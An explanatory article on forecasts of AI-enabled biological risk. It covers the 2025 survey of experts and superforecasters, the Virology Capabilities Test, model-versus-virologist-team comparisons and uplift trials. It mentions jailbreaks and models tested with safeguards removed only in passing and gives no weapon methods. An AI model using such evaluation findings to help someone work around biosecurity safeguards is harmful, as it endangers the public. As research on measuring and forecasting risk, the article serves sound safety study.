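# Expert and superforecaster predictions of AI-enabled biological risk milestones

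## What is being forecast, and who is asked

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on scientific papers, textbooks and online discussion, and can answer detailed questions about laboratory biology. A model that helps a student fix a failed experiment might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. It is hard to measure directly how much it would help. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the danger of biological weapons often rules out testing, and key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks stays confidential. Since 2022, researchers have therefore turned to the second-best option of asking well-chosen people to estimate dates and probabilities.

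The forecasts come from domain experts, who know biosecurity, virology or laboratory biology, and from superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Both groups forecast milestones, which are results defined precisely enough that someone can later check whether they have happened.

### Three kinds of milestone

The easiest milestone to observe is a test score. For example, a researcher can write a question about a student whose cultured cells keep dying, give it to a model, and compare the reply with an answer that specialists have agreed on. The test is quick, anyone with access can repeat it on newer models, and human experts can answer the same questions to set the standard. The main example below is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments.

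Finding out whether the model would have saved the student's cells requires a separate experiment. Researchers recruit people who have never grown cells and randomly assign half of them to use the internet and the other half to use the internet plus a model. Everyone works in a laboratory for weeks, and the researchers then count the surviving cultures. The model's uplift is how much better the group with the model does. Laboratory time is expensive, so the groups tend to be small, and if few people in either group succeed, the difference can be hard to distinguish from chance. Newer models may also have replaced the ones in the trial by the time the results come out.

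Other forecasts are about harm in the world, such as an epidemic that people cause. Suppose the probability of such an epidemic is 0.3% a year. The chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the yearly probability were five times as high, that chance would still be about 86%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence about which probability was right. If an epidemic did happen, investigators would have to work out whether people had caused it, and then whether an AI model had helped.

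A good test score does not establish uplift, because the question writer has already done part of the student's job by noticing that something went wrong, picking out the details that matter and putting them into the right words. At the bench, the student has to do all this, then judge the reply and carry it out by hand. Test designers have tried to narrow the gap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of troubleshooting questions, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose answers only people who have tried the protocol themselves should know. The questions are multiple choice, so they still don't test whether someone can keep cells alive. Every model in the comparison beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

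Some trials go further than a quiz but involve no laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude 4 models scored much higher. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recounts two similar trials of older models, with 45 and 100 participants, that found no statistically significant difference. All of these measured what people could write down, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies.

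Uplift in a laboratory does not establish harm either. Peppin and colleagues describe a series of steps from intention to release. A model that makes one step easier may leave the others as hard as before, and help with one step does little for a project that also lacks what it needs for others.

### How an elicitation study works

An elicitation study is a structured survey that collects probabilities or dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises one such survey, conducted in 2025 with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, an engineering-biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The expert group may be more concerned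 than biologists in general, since people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist does.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. "Will AI make pandemics more likely?" is too vague to score. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and they counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. The probability should be lower if accidents are excluded and higher if the death threshold is reduced, so two surveys can report different numbers even when their respondents agree. Many questions are also conditional, so respondents give a probability for the outbreak and then give it again assuming that some milestone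 has been reached.

Respondents normally answer alone at first, so that the most senior person in the field does not influence everyone else's forecasts. In many studies they then see one another's forecasts and reasons, and may revise their own. Parry and colleagues went back to their 77 respondents after three months, and 65 answered again. By then they had seen each other's predictions and the result of a laboratory trial they had been asked to forecast. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved noticeably closer together. They may have learned something, but people also drift towards a group's estimate simply because others hold it, so forecasts that agree closely can still be wrong.

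Researchers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people put the risk of an epidemic at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%. The mean is about 2.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% answer. High answers often skew the mean like this when most of the probabilities are small, because nobody can answer below zero to offset them.

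The median hides disagreement, so the spread of forecasts matters as much. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk was 0.3%, but it would be odd to call that the experts' view, because a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

Charts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey show a different interval, a 95% confidence interval for the median. It estimates how much the median might change if the institute surveyed another sample of similar people. With enough respondents, that interval can be narrow even when they disagree widely, so readers who mistake it for the range of opinion will overestimate how much the field agrees.

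### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project gave the title to the top 2% of its forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that they typically stayed in the top 2%, which luck alone would not produce. They scored higher than the other participants on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent longer deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. A statistical model that combined these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, accounting for about two fifths of the variation between forecasters.

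Whether the best amateur forecasters beat specialists is less clear than popular accounts suggest. One often-repeated claim is that they outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30%. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced the claim to an unpublished study, which had pooled the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. A fair comparison left an advantage of about 10%, which was not statistically significant. They also cite a project on 217 infectious-disease questions, in which experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts in that project had chosen to take part in forecasting, so experienced forecasters may have a larger lead over ordinary experts. Amateurs have also made poor forecasts. Shortly before the battle for Kyiv in February 2022, users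 of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Russian troops a 15% chance of entering the city, although US intelligence had been warning of an invasion since December.

Warren Hatch, who heads Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, criticized a 2022 review of this kind because most of the research it covered did not include superforecasters. He would rather combine experts and superforecasters than pit them against each other. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the infectious-disease result is consistent with it.

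People who know more about a subject may forecast it worse, partly because academic work rewards explaining how something could happen more than estimating how often it does. Most experts also never have their forecasts scored. Forecasters need a public record to gain credibility, as IFP points out, while an expert can rely on publications and a job title. An expert may also have an employer or a reputation that makes it risky to answer frankly. Nobody is an expert in everything that the questions about novices and language models involve. A virologist knows the laboratory work but has no special knowledge of how fast software improves, and after twenty years in the lab she may misremember what a beginner can do.

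Superforecasters earned the title mainly on political questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. That record is weak evidence that they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk in a field they have only read up on.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Respondents to these surveys draw on an older argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of the pipette, a precise dropper biologists use to move liquids. A beginner will read in the instructions to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the instrument and the state of the sample, and students sometimes try more than 50 times before they succeed. One reader who had handled DNA replied that this was somewhat exaggerated and that basic coordination is enough for most solutions.

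In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes the strongest historical case that skill is the barrier. She describes how a Soviet institute sent a finished weapon design to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant had extensive protocols, samples and professional staff, but still took five years to succeed. Staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute worked beside them, and even then they needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. If professionals could not follow full documentation, she reasons, a novice with a chatbot is in a worse position. The plant was part of a state programme, so it is an imperfect guide to what a small group would need.

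She also argues that a model's troubleshooting advice is most useful to experienced people, who need it least, because a novice cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one stated confidently.

An attacker needs materials and motive as well as skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, adds that biological weapons suit almost nobody's purposes because an attacker can neither time nor aim them. She also asked two specialists how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000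 to 10,000 in academia alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. Since informed people disagree this much about the present, wide spreads in forecasts for 2028 are to be expected.

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) deny that the work depends on skills that can't be put into words. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and to scientists' efforts to document how they construct viruses. From these cases they derive a list of "elements of success" that a model can put into language, and they report that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. The explosives case is chemistry, where nothing has to be kept alive, and accurate guidance in a dialogue is the same kind of evidence as a test score. Still, their argument is a strong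 reply to anyone who thinks calling a skill "tacit" settles the question, because much of what experts call tacit has just not been written down.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, analyses the problem better than either camp by separating kinds of knowledge. He expects AI assistants to help little with muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. He thinks they could help more with small adjustments that nobody bothered to document, because these can be put into words, and with "communal" knowledge, which arises where several specialities meet and which a model trained on all of them might supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley flatly disagrees about communal knowledge. In her view, it belongs to a team that has worked together, no member holds all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

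The argument from rarity depends on who has the skill. Ten thousand biologists earn doctorates each year and almost no attacks occur, which shows that biologists rarely want to kill people. This is much weaker evidence about people who want to kill but lack the training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, fears that AI will give those people the ability.

A laboratory trial can test part of this. If novices lack hands-on skill that advice can't replace, most should fail with or without a model. If advice can replace it, the group with the model should do better. If biologists have overrated the difficulty, both groups should do well. Anthropic saw roughly this last result in a 2024 pilot, which found no sign of uplift and surprisingly good work from everyone, including the people who had only the internet. But the pilot had eight participants and fairly basic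 protocols, so it provides only limited evidence. Such trials also don't measure motive, so two forecasters who agree on exactly how many novices will succeed can still disagree widely about the chance of an epidemic.

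## The 2025 survey: when experts expected the milestones

Between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters when language models would reach certain milestones in biology. It also asked how much each milestone would add to the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reported the results that July. Most experts expected the milestones in the 2030s. OpenAI's o3 model met the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) milestone by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

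The institute calls this the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Its authors include Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project; Luca Righetti of GovAI, which researches AI governance; and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. SecureBio was already testing models on the VCT, and TIME reports that the respondents did not know this.

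### The respondents

About 36 of the 46 experts (78%) held a doctorate, and the most common fields of study were a branch of biology (46%) and medicine (26%). Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and "wet lab" research, meaning hands-on experiments with cells and other biological material. Another 11 reported expertise only in biosecurity, and 8 only in wet lab research.

The experts who came from workshops on AI and biosecurity had presumably followed language models for a while, but a molecular biology professor may have had little reason to. The superforecasters may have learned in geopolitical tournaments to check how fast something has been changing before forecasting it.

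The institute reportedly invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect between 5 and 15 hours of work, and about 3% of them completed the survey. People willing to spend that long forecasting AI and epidemics probably think the subject matters, and people who worry about AI often expect it to improve quickly. If that was true of the respondents, biologists in general would have given even later dates than they did.

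The groups are also too small for fine comparisons. With 22 people, a standard 95% interval for the median runs from about the 6th-lowest answer to the 17th. If those answers were 2028 and 2038, a superforecaster median of 2032 would be hard to distinguish from an expert median of 2035. A comparison between the 8 laboratory-only experts and the 11 biosecurity-only experts would be even less reliable.

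### What the survey asked

Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each with a model that had some new capability. According to the memo accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the scenarios placed the evaluation results in the first quarter of 2026. Fixing the date let respondents compare capabilities without guessing which would come first. They gave their own expected dates in a separate question.

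Respondents also estimated the risk with various safeguards in place, assuming that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise a live virus. One safeguard required developers to keep the most capable models proprietary, so that outsiders could not download them. The institute paired this with measures against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Another legally required companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

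The capabilities ranged from a test score to a measured effect on people in a laboratory, and some would be much easier to verify than others.

The VCT is the easiest to check. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it consists of 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, that its designers developed with 57 virologists. Many of the questions came from niche problems the virologists had faced in their own experiments, and the designers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

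Judging whether a model has matched a team of virologists requires the team's score on the same test. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* places the study that measured the teams after the survey, and presents it as a response to what the experts had said about risk. Respondents therefore seem to have been forecasting when models would reach a score that nobody yet knew. A respondent who expected a team to get 90% would have had reason to give a later date than one who expected 40%, even if both expected models to improve at the same speed.

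Another milestone was strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute states that o3 can match top virologists on the VCT, but says only that models have "likely" met the long-form milestone. It may be more cautious about the second claim because careful graders can disagree about whether an answer in a model's own words is correct, complete and usable, and because "strong" also needs defining.

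The milestones about novices are the hardest to check because they require a laboratory trial. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a separate report by one of the survey's authors, sets a precise threshold for one such milestone, an "AI lab coach". A randomised trial must show that a model enables an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to synthesise a virus.

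Righetti's threshold includes the word "additional", so it measures how much the model raises the success rate. If 9% of the group with only the internet succeed and 12% of the group with the model do, the increase is three percentage points, far short of the threshold. A loose reading of "AI enables 10% of non-experts" would still count as met, because more than 10% of novices succeeded with AI. In practice the two readings may give similar results, because Righetti estimates that only about 1% of people with such degrees could do the work without AI.

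His figure also depends on his choice of science and engineering graduates. For people without a relevant degree, he puts it at about 0.1%, a tenth as high. Someone who reads "non-expert" as a recent chemistry graduate should therefore probably give an earlier date than someone who reads it as a random adult.

A milestone of this kind can also come well before anyone knows about it. Suppose a model released in 2027 could help 10% of novices, but the results of the first adequate trial don't come out until 2030. Two respondents who agree completely about AI might then give different answers, one 2027 and the other 2030. Even when the milestone is a test score, the delay can exceed a year if nobody has published the test.

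### Matching a team or beating the best of five

Descriptions of the virology milestone differ among the abstract, the institute's summary, press coverage and the online forum announcement, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

| Where the description appears | What the model has to do | When respondents expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Match "a top performing team of virologists" | Median respondent: after 2030 |
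| Forecasting Research Institute, main text | Match "the top team of experts" | Most participants: after 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, caption to the chart of forecasts | "Outperform the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists" | Dates shown in the chart |
| *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* | Match "expert teams" | Not "until at least 2030" |
| TIME | "Surpass human performance" | Most respondents: after 2030 |

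The caption is the most specific of these and appears on the chart of the timing forecasts, so it is probably the closest to the milestone respondents were forecasting. The text about matching a team mostly concerns the risk scenario. The survey may have used "match" in its questions about risk and "outperform" in its questions about dates.

The choice between those two verbs makes little difference. On 322 questions, a tie and a win can differ by a single question, or about a third of a percentage point. If a model ties with the best team this spring, its successor will probably beat that team by the autumn.

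Which humans the model has to beat matters much more. Suppose five teams score 30%, 33%, 36%, 39% and 47%. A model that scores 40% beats the average of 37% and four of the five teams, but not the best one. The best-team standard also depends on the number of teams, because adding five more could raise the best score but not lower it.

Individual virologists set a much lower standard, and models had passed it before the survey began. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, which put it at the 75th percentile of the experts. A model had therefore met the loosest description of the milestone in the table, surpassing human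 performance, about ten months before the first respondent answered.

TIME's article correctly concludes that AI can now do "the very thing" the forecasters had been asked about, but it bases this on SecureBio's finding, published in April 2025, that leading models outperform virologists with PhDs. That finding alone would not have shown that the forecasts were wrong, because it compares models with individuals, and the forecasters had been asked about a team, which can pool what its members know. Williams and colleagues also tested teams and found that models had crossed that threshold too.

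### The dates

A date forecast can involve two medians. An expert's own median is the year by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. For example, a virologist who sees a 10% chance that models will reach a milestone by 2027, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2045 has a median date of 2032. The group's median is the median of these personal dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's charts of "the distribution of median forecasts" most likely show how these personal dates are spread out.

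The institute reports that most experts thought the capabilities in general would likely arrive between 2030 and 2040. A safety team that expects novices to get serious help from models in 2030 has to start work on safeguards now, while one that expects it in 2040 could reasonably wait to see how the next few models turn out. The median respondent expected the VCT milestone later than 2030, at least five years after the survey closed.

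According to the institute's summary, both the experts and the superforecasters predicted that models would take until 2030 to reach particular capabilities that increase risk. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the late dates, that biologists don't follow AI. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at questions outside their own field, but they seem to have done no better than the biologists here, or at least not well enough to predict the right decade.

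A forecaster whose median date is 2031 can still give the milestone some chance of arriving in 2025. Suppose that in January 2025 he gave even odds that it would arrive by January 2031, and thought its chance of arriving in the next twelve months would stay the same until it did. That chance would be about 11% a year, because six years at 11% leave about a 50% chance that the milestone hasn't arrived. For the first three months, the chance would be just under 3%, so he would have put the odds of what happened at about 1 in 35.

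That is a bad miss for a single question, but the survey covered thirteen milestones. If each had an independent 3% chance of arriving in those three months, at least one would arrive about a third of the time. That estimate is too high, because a single better model can meet several milestones at once and respondents must have dated some of them well after 2031. Still, one early arrival on a list of thirteen is much less surprising than an early arrival on a single question picked in advance. Two early arrivals are harder to attribute to luck, and the institute thinks models have probably met the long-form milestone as well.

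The errors visible by July 2025 are also a biased sample. Most of the forecast dates lie in the 2030s, so nobody will find out until then if a forecast was too early, whereas a milestone that arrives early shows within months that a forecast was too late. The first errors to appear are therefore bound to be underestimates of AI, even if respondents erred equally often in both directions. The VCT result is good evidence that respondents misjudged that test, but weaker evidence about the milestones involving novices.

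### Why the dates were late

The institute has described the mistake in two ways. A heading in its summary says experts underestimated "current" capabilities, while *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* says they underestimated AI progress. TIME likewise writes that the forecasters showed a lack of understanding of how fast AI improves. These are different mistakes, because a forecaster could be right about the rate of progress and still get a milestone's date wrong by misjudging what AI can already do.

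On the VCT, I think the evidence fits a mistake about the starting point at least as well as one about speed.

Two months before the survey opened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already outscored about three quarters of individual virologists. To answer "after 2030", a respondent who knew this would have had to believe either that teams do vastly better than individuals or that progress was about to slow sharply. Without that knowledge, a respondent might reasonably have assumed that models were still well behind a single expert, and allowed several years for them to catch up and several more to overtake a team.

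Respondents may also have overestimated the human experts. Specialists answering questions in their own areas averaged only 22.1%, because the designers made the test so hard. Many people would guess that a virologist gets most virology questions right. A respondent who assumed this would have set the bar for a top team far too high, and could have given a late date even if they judged the models' abilities correctly.

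Neither explanation fits the novice milestones well. Nobody had a hidden result for those milestones in early 2025, and a late date could mean that experts thought advice does not replace practice, or only that they expected good trials to take years to organise.

The experts probably also underestimated how fast AI was improving. Parry and colleagues, who also work with the institute, later remarked that benchmark results had been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations, which suggests that the VCT was not an isolated case. Giving the same experts the current scores and asking them for new dates could help separate the two explanations. Those who had only been wrong about the starting point should forecast the next few test results fairly well, while those who had misjudged the speed should again give dates that are too late. The institute told TIME that it planned to return to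 the same experts, though its stated purpose was to find out whether their risk estimates had risen as much as they had said they would.

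## The virology test: how models compared with teams of virologists

Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can do the job of an experienced colleague in a virology laboratory. They published it in April 2025 with scores for virologists working alone. The milestone in the 2025 survey was for a model to match the best of several teams of virologists, so the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio also gave the test to teams.

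### Questions and scoring

A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recognised this from graduate school, where students would show pictures of their cells and pages of their notebooks to people with two to twenty years of experience in a technique and ask them what to try.

SecureBio recruited the question writers by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Writers needed at least one year of graduate research, and averaged almost six. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with a search engine and dropped any they could answer. That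 left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. AI Frontiers gives a lower figure of 57 virologists, which may count only those with questions in the final set.

Because of the search filter, a beginner can't easily look up the answers. But the information may still be online, scattered across papers, patents and forum posts that no beginner would think to combine. Language models are trained on much of that material, so a question that is very hard to search for can be fairly easy for a model.

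SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The remaining methods are standard ones that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at troubleshooting virology, and SecureBio notes that the test does not measure hazard itself.

In the multiple-choice version, each question comes with between four and ten statements, and the respondent has to pick all the correct ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first openly downloadable model, writes the scoring rule as

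$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i]$$

where N is the number of questions, S is the set of correct statements for a question, and Ŝ is the set that the respondent picked. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so someone who gets nine statements out of ten right scores the same as someone who gets none right. A person who flips a coin for every statement will get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

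This rule makes the scores look lower than most people would expect, and it magnifies differences between test-takers. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right about 22% of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 87% of the time gets it right about 43% of the time, which is almost twice as often, although their accuracy on a single statement is only nine percentage points higher.

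### Individual virologists

Virology is a broad field, so SecureBio asked each virologist to name their areas of expertise and gave them questions from those areas. This avoided marking down an expert on one technique for not knowing another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, reports that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

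OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, while the virologists averaged 22.1%. These averages are not quite comparable because each virologist answered only a selection of the questions, so SecureBio also compared the models with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered. On this fairer comparison, o3 beat 94% of the virologists and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile.

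A few virologists agreed on each answer in the key after review, so the test measures how often someone reaches that consensus. Individual experts did worse at this than SecureBio had expected, and models did better. SecureBio's explanation is that models have learned the views of many specialists from their training data, so asking one is a bit like polling a crowd. If this is right, the comparison was rather lopsided, because each virologist worked alone.

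The test also barred virologists from consulting colleagues, whom they would normally ask about a failed experiment. SecureBio's announcement gives a first-hand example. The 22.1% average is therefore a fair measure of what a virologist knows or can look up in half an hour, but it probably understates how well a working laboratory solves its problems.

After the test, SecureBio asked some participants whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. The biologists in the 2025 forecasting survey were different people, but they may have had equally little experience with the models.

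### Five teams of virologists

Letting the humans work together makes the comparison less lopsided. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio did this after the survey in a baselining study, which gives people the same test as the models to set the score that counts as expert level. They compared five teams of virologists and used the best team's score as the standard, which o3 matched as of April 2025.

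The institute's summaries of this result leave out the best team's score, any margin of error, how the teams were formed, and what time and tools they had. These details could matter a lot. Five specialists in the same technique will do worse on a broad test than five people from different fields, and a team with an afternoon per question should beat one with ten minutes.

If the 322 questions are a random sample of the problems that virologists could have written, o3's score of 43.8% has a 95% interval of about 38% to 49%. If a team answered only 100 questions, its score would be uncertain by almost ten percentage points in each direction. A model and a team could therefore appear level when one is really several points better, so "match" describes such a result better than "beat".

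o3's advantage over individual virologists did not guarantee that it would beat a team of them. The virologist from the earlier example judges 78% of statements correctly and gets 22% of six-statement questions right. If five such virologists voted on every statement and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 93% of the time, and the team would get about 63% of the questions right. The team would easily beat o3, even though o3 easily beats each member individually.

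Real teams gain less than this. Virologists learn from the same textbooks and supervisors, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a confident colleague can talk the others out of a correct answer. If only one member knows the technique in question, voting may even make the team's answer worse. A team might therefore do no better than one of its members. The individual scores are compatible with a best-team score from the low twenties to above 60%, and o3's score is near the middle of that range. Before the baselining study, someone who knew that o3 had beaten 94% of individual virologists could still reasonably have bet that the best team would outscore o3.

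The team comparison also better matches how the answer key was made. A few virologists settled each answer together, much as a team does when taking the test. Keeping up with such a team is more impressive than outscoring people working alone.

Five teams is still a small sample. If the institute had recruited a sixth team in the same way, it would have had a one in six chance of beating the other five, since each of the six would be equally likely to come first. o3 matched the best of these five teams, but a different group of virologists, or the same group with more practice working together, might have scored higher. The small sample doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because the survey's chart of expected dates also refers to the best of five teams. But the result doesn't show that a model has reached the limit of what human virologists can do.

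### How far off the forecasts were

The dates in order are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google releases Gemini 1.5 Pro, which later proves to beat the median virologist |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Experts and superforecasters answer the survey |
| April 2025 | SecureBio and colleagues publish the test; o3 reaches the level of the best team |
| July 2025 | The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the survey and the team result |
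| First quarter of 2026 | Date at which the survey's hypothetical scenarios placed the test results |
| After 2030 | Median respondent's date for the milestone |

The test became widely known almost at once. The OECD's database of AI incidents includes an entry dated 22 April, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025).

"After 2030" means January 2031 at the earliest, which is five years and eight months after the end of April 2025. The institute's looser wording elsewhere, "until at least 2030", shortens the gap to four years and eight months. Counting from the end of the survey, the median respondent expected a wait of at least 70 months, and the actual wait was about two months.

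These are minimum figures. The institute has not said how far beyond 2030 the median date was, and although it reports that a model matched the best team in April 2025, an earlier model may already have done so. Even the survey's hypothetical scenarios asked respondents to imagine the result arriving in early 2026, almost a year too late.

Nobody could have scored the forecast in April, because the team result came out only in July. The delay was much longer for the comparison with individual virologists, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had been available for about 14 months before the test's publication showed that it beat the median expert. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* takes this as an argument for more rigorous testing before release. Anyone can use a model from the day it comes out, so until it is tested, developers and governments are making decisions based on outdated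 information about what AI can do.

### The milestone that models have "likely" met

The institute has been more cautious about the other milestone, which is strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Evidence from similar tests is mixed.

Anthropic, for example, gives its models a set of long-form virology tasks before release. *AI and Biological Risk*, a review of such results, reports that Claude Opus 4 passed the company's threshold on one of these tasks but remained below the thresholds on other tests of knowledge and multi-step work. The review adds that this reading of the results is uncertain. The tasks may also differ from the questions the forecasters had in mind. But if one of the leading models of 2025 passes one long-form test and falls short on several related ones, whether it has "strong performance" depends heavily on the choice of test and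 threshold.

Zhang and colleagues ran into further problems with their own long-form virology set. They scored a model's refusals as zero, which makes sense for finding out what a user would get but is a poor measure of what the model knows. They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the version for human participants. They gave the key scientific paper for the task to every participant but not to the models, so people without a model already had much of what they needed. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, a second team can rerun a model on an exact-match test and expect nearly the same score. "Likely" seems about right for the long-form milestone.

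### Scores since o3

Models have improved since April 2025, and some of the clearest recent figures come from a companion test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Its 200 text-only questions cover routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and they use the same exact-match scoring as the VCT. According to SecureBio, a score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

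In 2026 Reflection AI ran the full test three times, without tools, on each of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All 13 scored well above the expert reference. The weakest scored 43.2%, Reflection's own Beam scored 48.5%, and the two highest-scoring models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 59.3% and 59%.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report 49.2% for language models working alone on the same test, in a study of mainly the leading proprietary models of mid-2025. The test setup may have differed between the two studies, so the ten-point difference is only approximate. Still, it suggests that the best downloadable models of 2026 are at least as good at this kind of question as proprietary models were a year earlier. That matters for policy because a company can monitor or block people who use a model on its servers, but not people who have downloaded it.

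Molecular biology is less specialised than virology, so these scores are indirect evidence about the VCT. Comparing VCT scores over time also takes some care, because developers of text-only models have to leave out the questions that include an image, which make up more than two thirds of the test. A score on the remaining 101 questions isn't directly comparable with o3's 43.8% on all 322.

Higher scores are also less informative than they used to be. SecureBio found several cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer, and the models may sometimes have been right. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect virologist would score 90%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the experts' mistakes. Nobody knows the true error rate, but as models get further ahead of the people who wrote the key, it becomes harder to tell whether the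 model or the key is wrong when they disagree. SecureBio acknowledges this problem and says it is considering how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

### Does the result hold up?

It is unlikely that o3 was trained on the answers. SecureBio published the test the same month o3 reached the team standard, too late to have influenced its training. SecureBio had been running models on the questions for some time before publication, so a company could in principle have kept them. But models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all beat the median virologist, and it is hard to believe that all three companies had trained on unpublished questions.

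The risk is greater for later models. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two other tests, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. The VCT was not among the affected tests. Even without a leak, developers can raise a score by training on many similar questions, and they have a reason to do so when a test is well known. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore be specific to this style of question.

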